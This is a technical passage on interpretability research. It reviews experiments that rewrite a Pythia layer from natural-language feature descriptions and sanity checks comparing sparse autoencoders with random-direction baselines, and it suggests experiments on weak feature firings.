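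If descriptions captured everything important about features, a model should still work when its activations are predicted from the descriptions alone. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried this with Pythia-160M, a small language model:

1. They trained a skip-transcoder on the neurons of the sixth layer, with 32,768 features of which 32 were active on each token.
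2. A language model wrote a short description of each feature.
3. Another language model, Llama 3 8B, rated from 0 to 9 how well the last token of a text fitted each description.
4. They rescaled the ratings so that each feature's predicted activations had the same distribution as its real ones, and kept the 32 highest on each token.
5. They ran the rest of Pythia on these predictions and measured the loss.

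Pythia's normal loss on the test texts was 3.19 nats per token. With the transcoder's real activations, the loss rose to that of a Pythia version trained on 25% of the data. With predicted activations, it rose to that of a version trained on 10–15%. Replacing the transcoder's output with zeros gave a statistically similar result. The exact increases appear only in a chart, as medians of the absolute change in loss. An SAE on the residual stream did about as badly.

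Weak firing directly explains very little of this failure. Paulo and Belrose attribute it mainly to false positives, where a feature is predicted to be active but its real activation is exactly zero. Before rescaling, the predictions were right for only about 80% of inactive features. On a token with 32 active features, that 20% error rate produces around 6,500 false activations, and even a 1% rate would produce more than 300.

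Rescaling removed many false activations but also set many correct ones to zero. The result depended heavily on how accurate the rescaling was. Matching the predictions to the real distribution on the test texts themselves, instead of on a separate sample, gave a better result than zeroing. That version uses information about the correct activations, so it isn't a fair test of the descriptions, but it shows that poor calibration caused part of the failure.

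Weak firings could still have contributed indirectly, through the examples used to write a description. Including weak firings on unrelated text could have made the description too broad and caused more false positives, while including only strong firings could have made it miss real uses of the feature. The experiment doesn't measure either effect.

In a modified version of the experiment, a researcher could give the predictor the list of active features, so that it only has to predict their strengths. If the loss then fell close to that of the real transcoder, false positives and missed features would account for most of the failure. If the loss stayed high, the researcher could replace only the weak activations with predictions, then only the strong ones, and compare the resulting losses.

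Newer methods describe the whole vector x instead of individual features. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) discusses natural language autoencoders, in which one language model turns a vector into text and another turns the text back into a vector. They could help detect content that several weak features carry together, for example if researchers compare the text before and after removing those firings. But the texts contain false claims about the model's input, and further training doesn't make these less frequent, so researchers would need to check a changed description against the model's behaviour.

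### Why a high interpretability score isn't enough

A dictionary can score well on interpretability even if most of each feature's direction is random. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder was fixed at random values. In a "soft-frozen" version, decoder directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

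They scored 200 features from each SAE with the kind of detection test Quirke and colleagues used, but the language model wrote each description from up to 15 of the strongest examples. Each feature was tested on 50 active and 50 inactive texts. For one design, trained on Gemma-2-2B, average accuracy was 0.90 for the ordinary SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. The baselines also came close to the ordinary SAEs on two other standard tests, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 for identifying concepts from single features and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts.

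Soft-frozen directions are far from random. A cosine of 0.8 leaves room for a learned component of length 0.6, which is large in a space where random directions have cosines of around 0.02. Dictionaries with a fully frozen part did noticeably worse. With the encoder fixed, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7, and the SAE explained 60% of the variance instead of 85%. Training clearly improves a dictionary, but interpretability scores barely differ between full training and a limited adjustment to random directions. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not a rejection of SAEs.

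The score can also be high when the weak range is poorly explained. If the language model correctly rejects all 50 inactive texts and recognises 40 of the 50 active ones, its accuracy is 0.90, but the 10 it misses could all be weak firings.

Their experiment with artificial data shows how a weak firing could carry information without representing a concept of its own. They built vectors with 100 entries from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The SAEs must have reconstructed part of the signal from directions that didn't match the true features. Some weak firings in a real SAE may come from such directions. Removing them would raise the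 reconstruction error and perhaps the loss, even though the features that fired don't correspond to anything the model computes.

Random baselines would help separate these cases. A researcher could remove weak firings from both an ordinary SAE and a soft-frozen one, removing the same total squared activation from each, and compare how much the loss rises. If it rises equally in both, the weak firings carry information the model uses, but there is little reason to credit the particular features that training found. A larger rise in the ordinary SAE would be better evidence that its weak firings follow the model's own computation.
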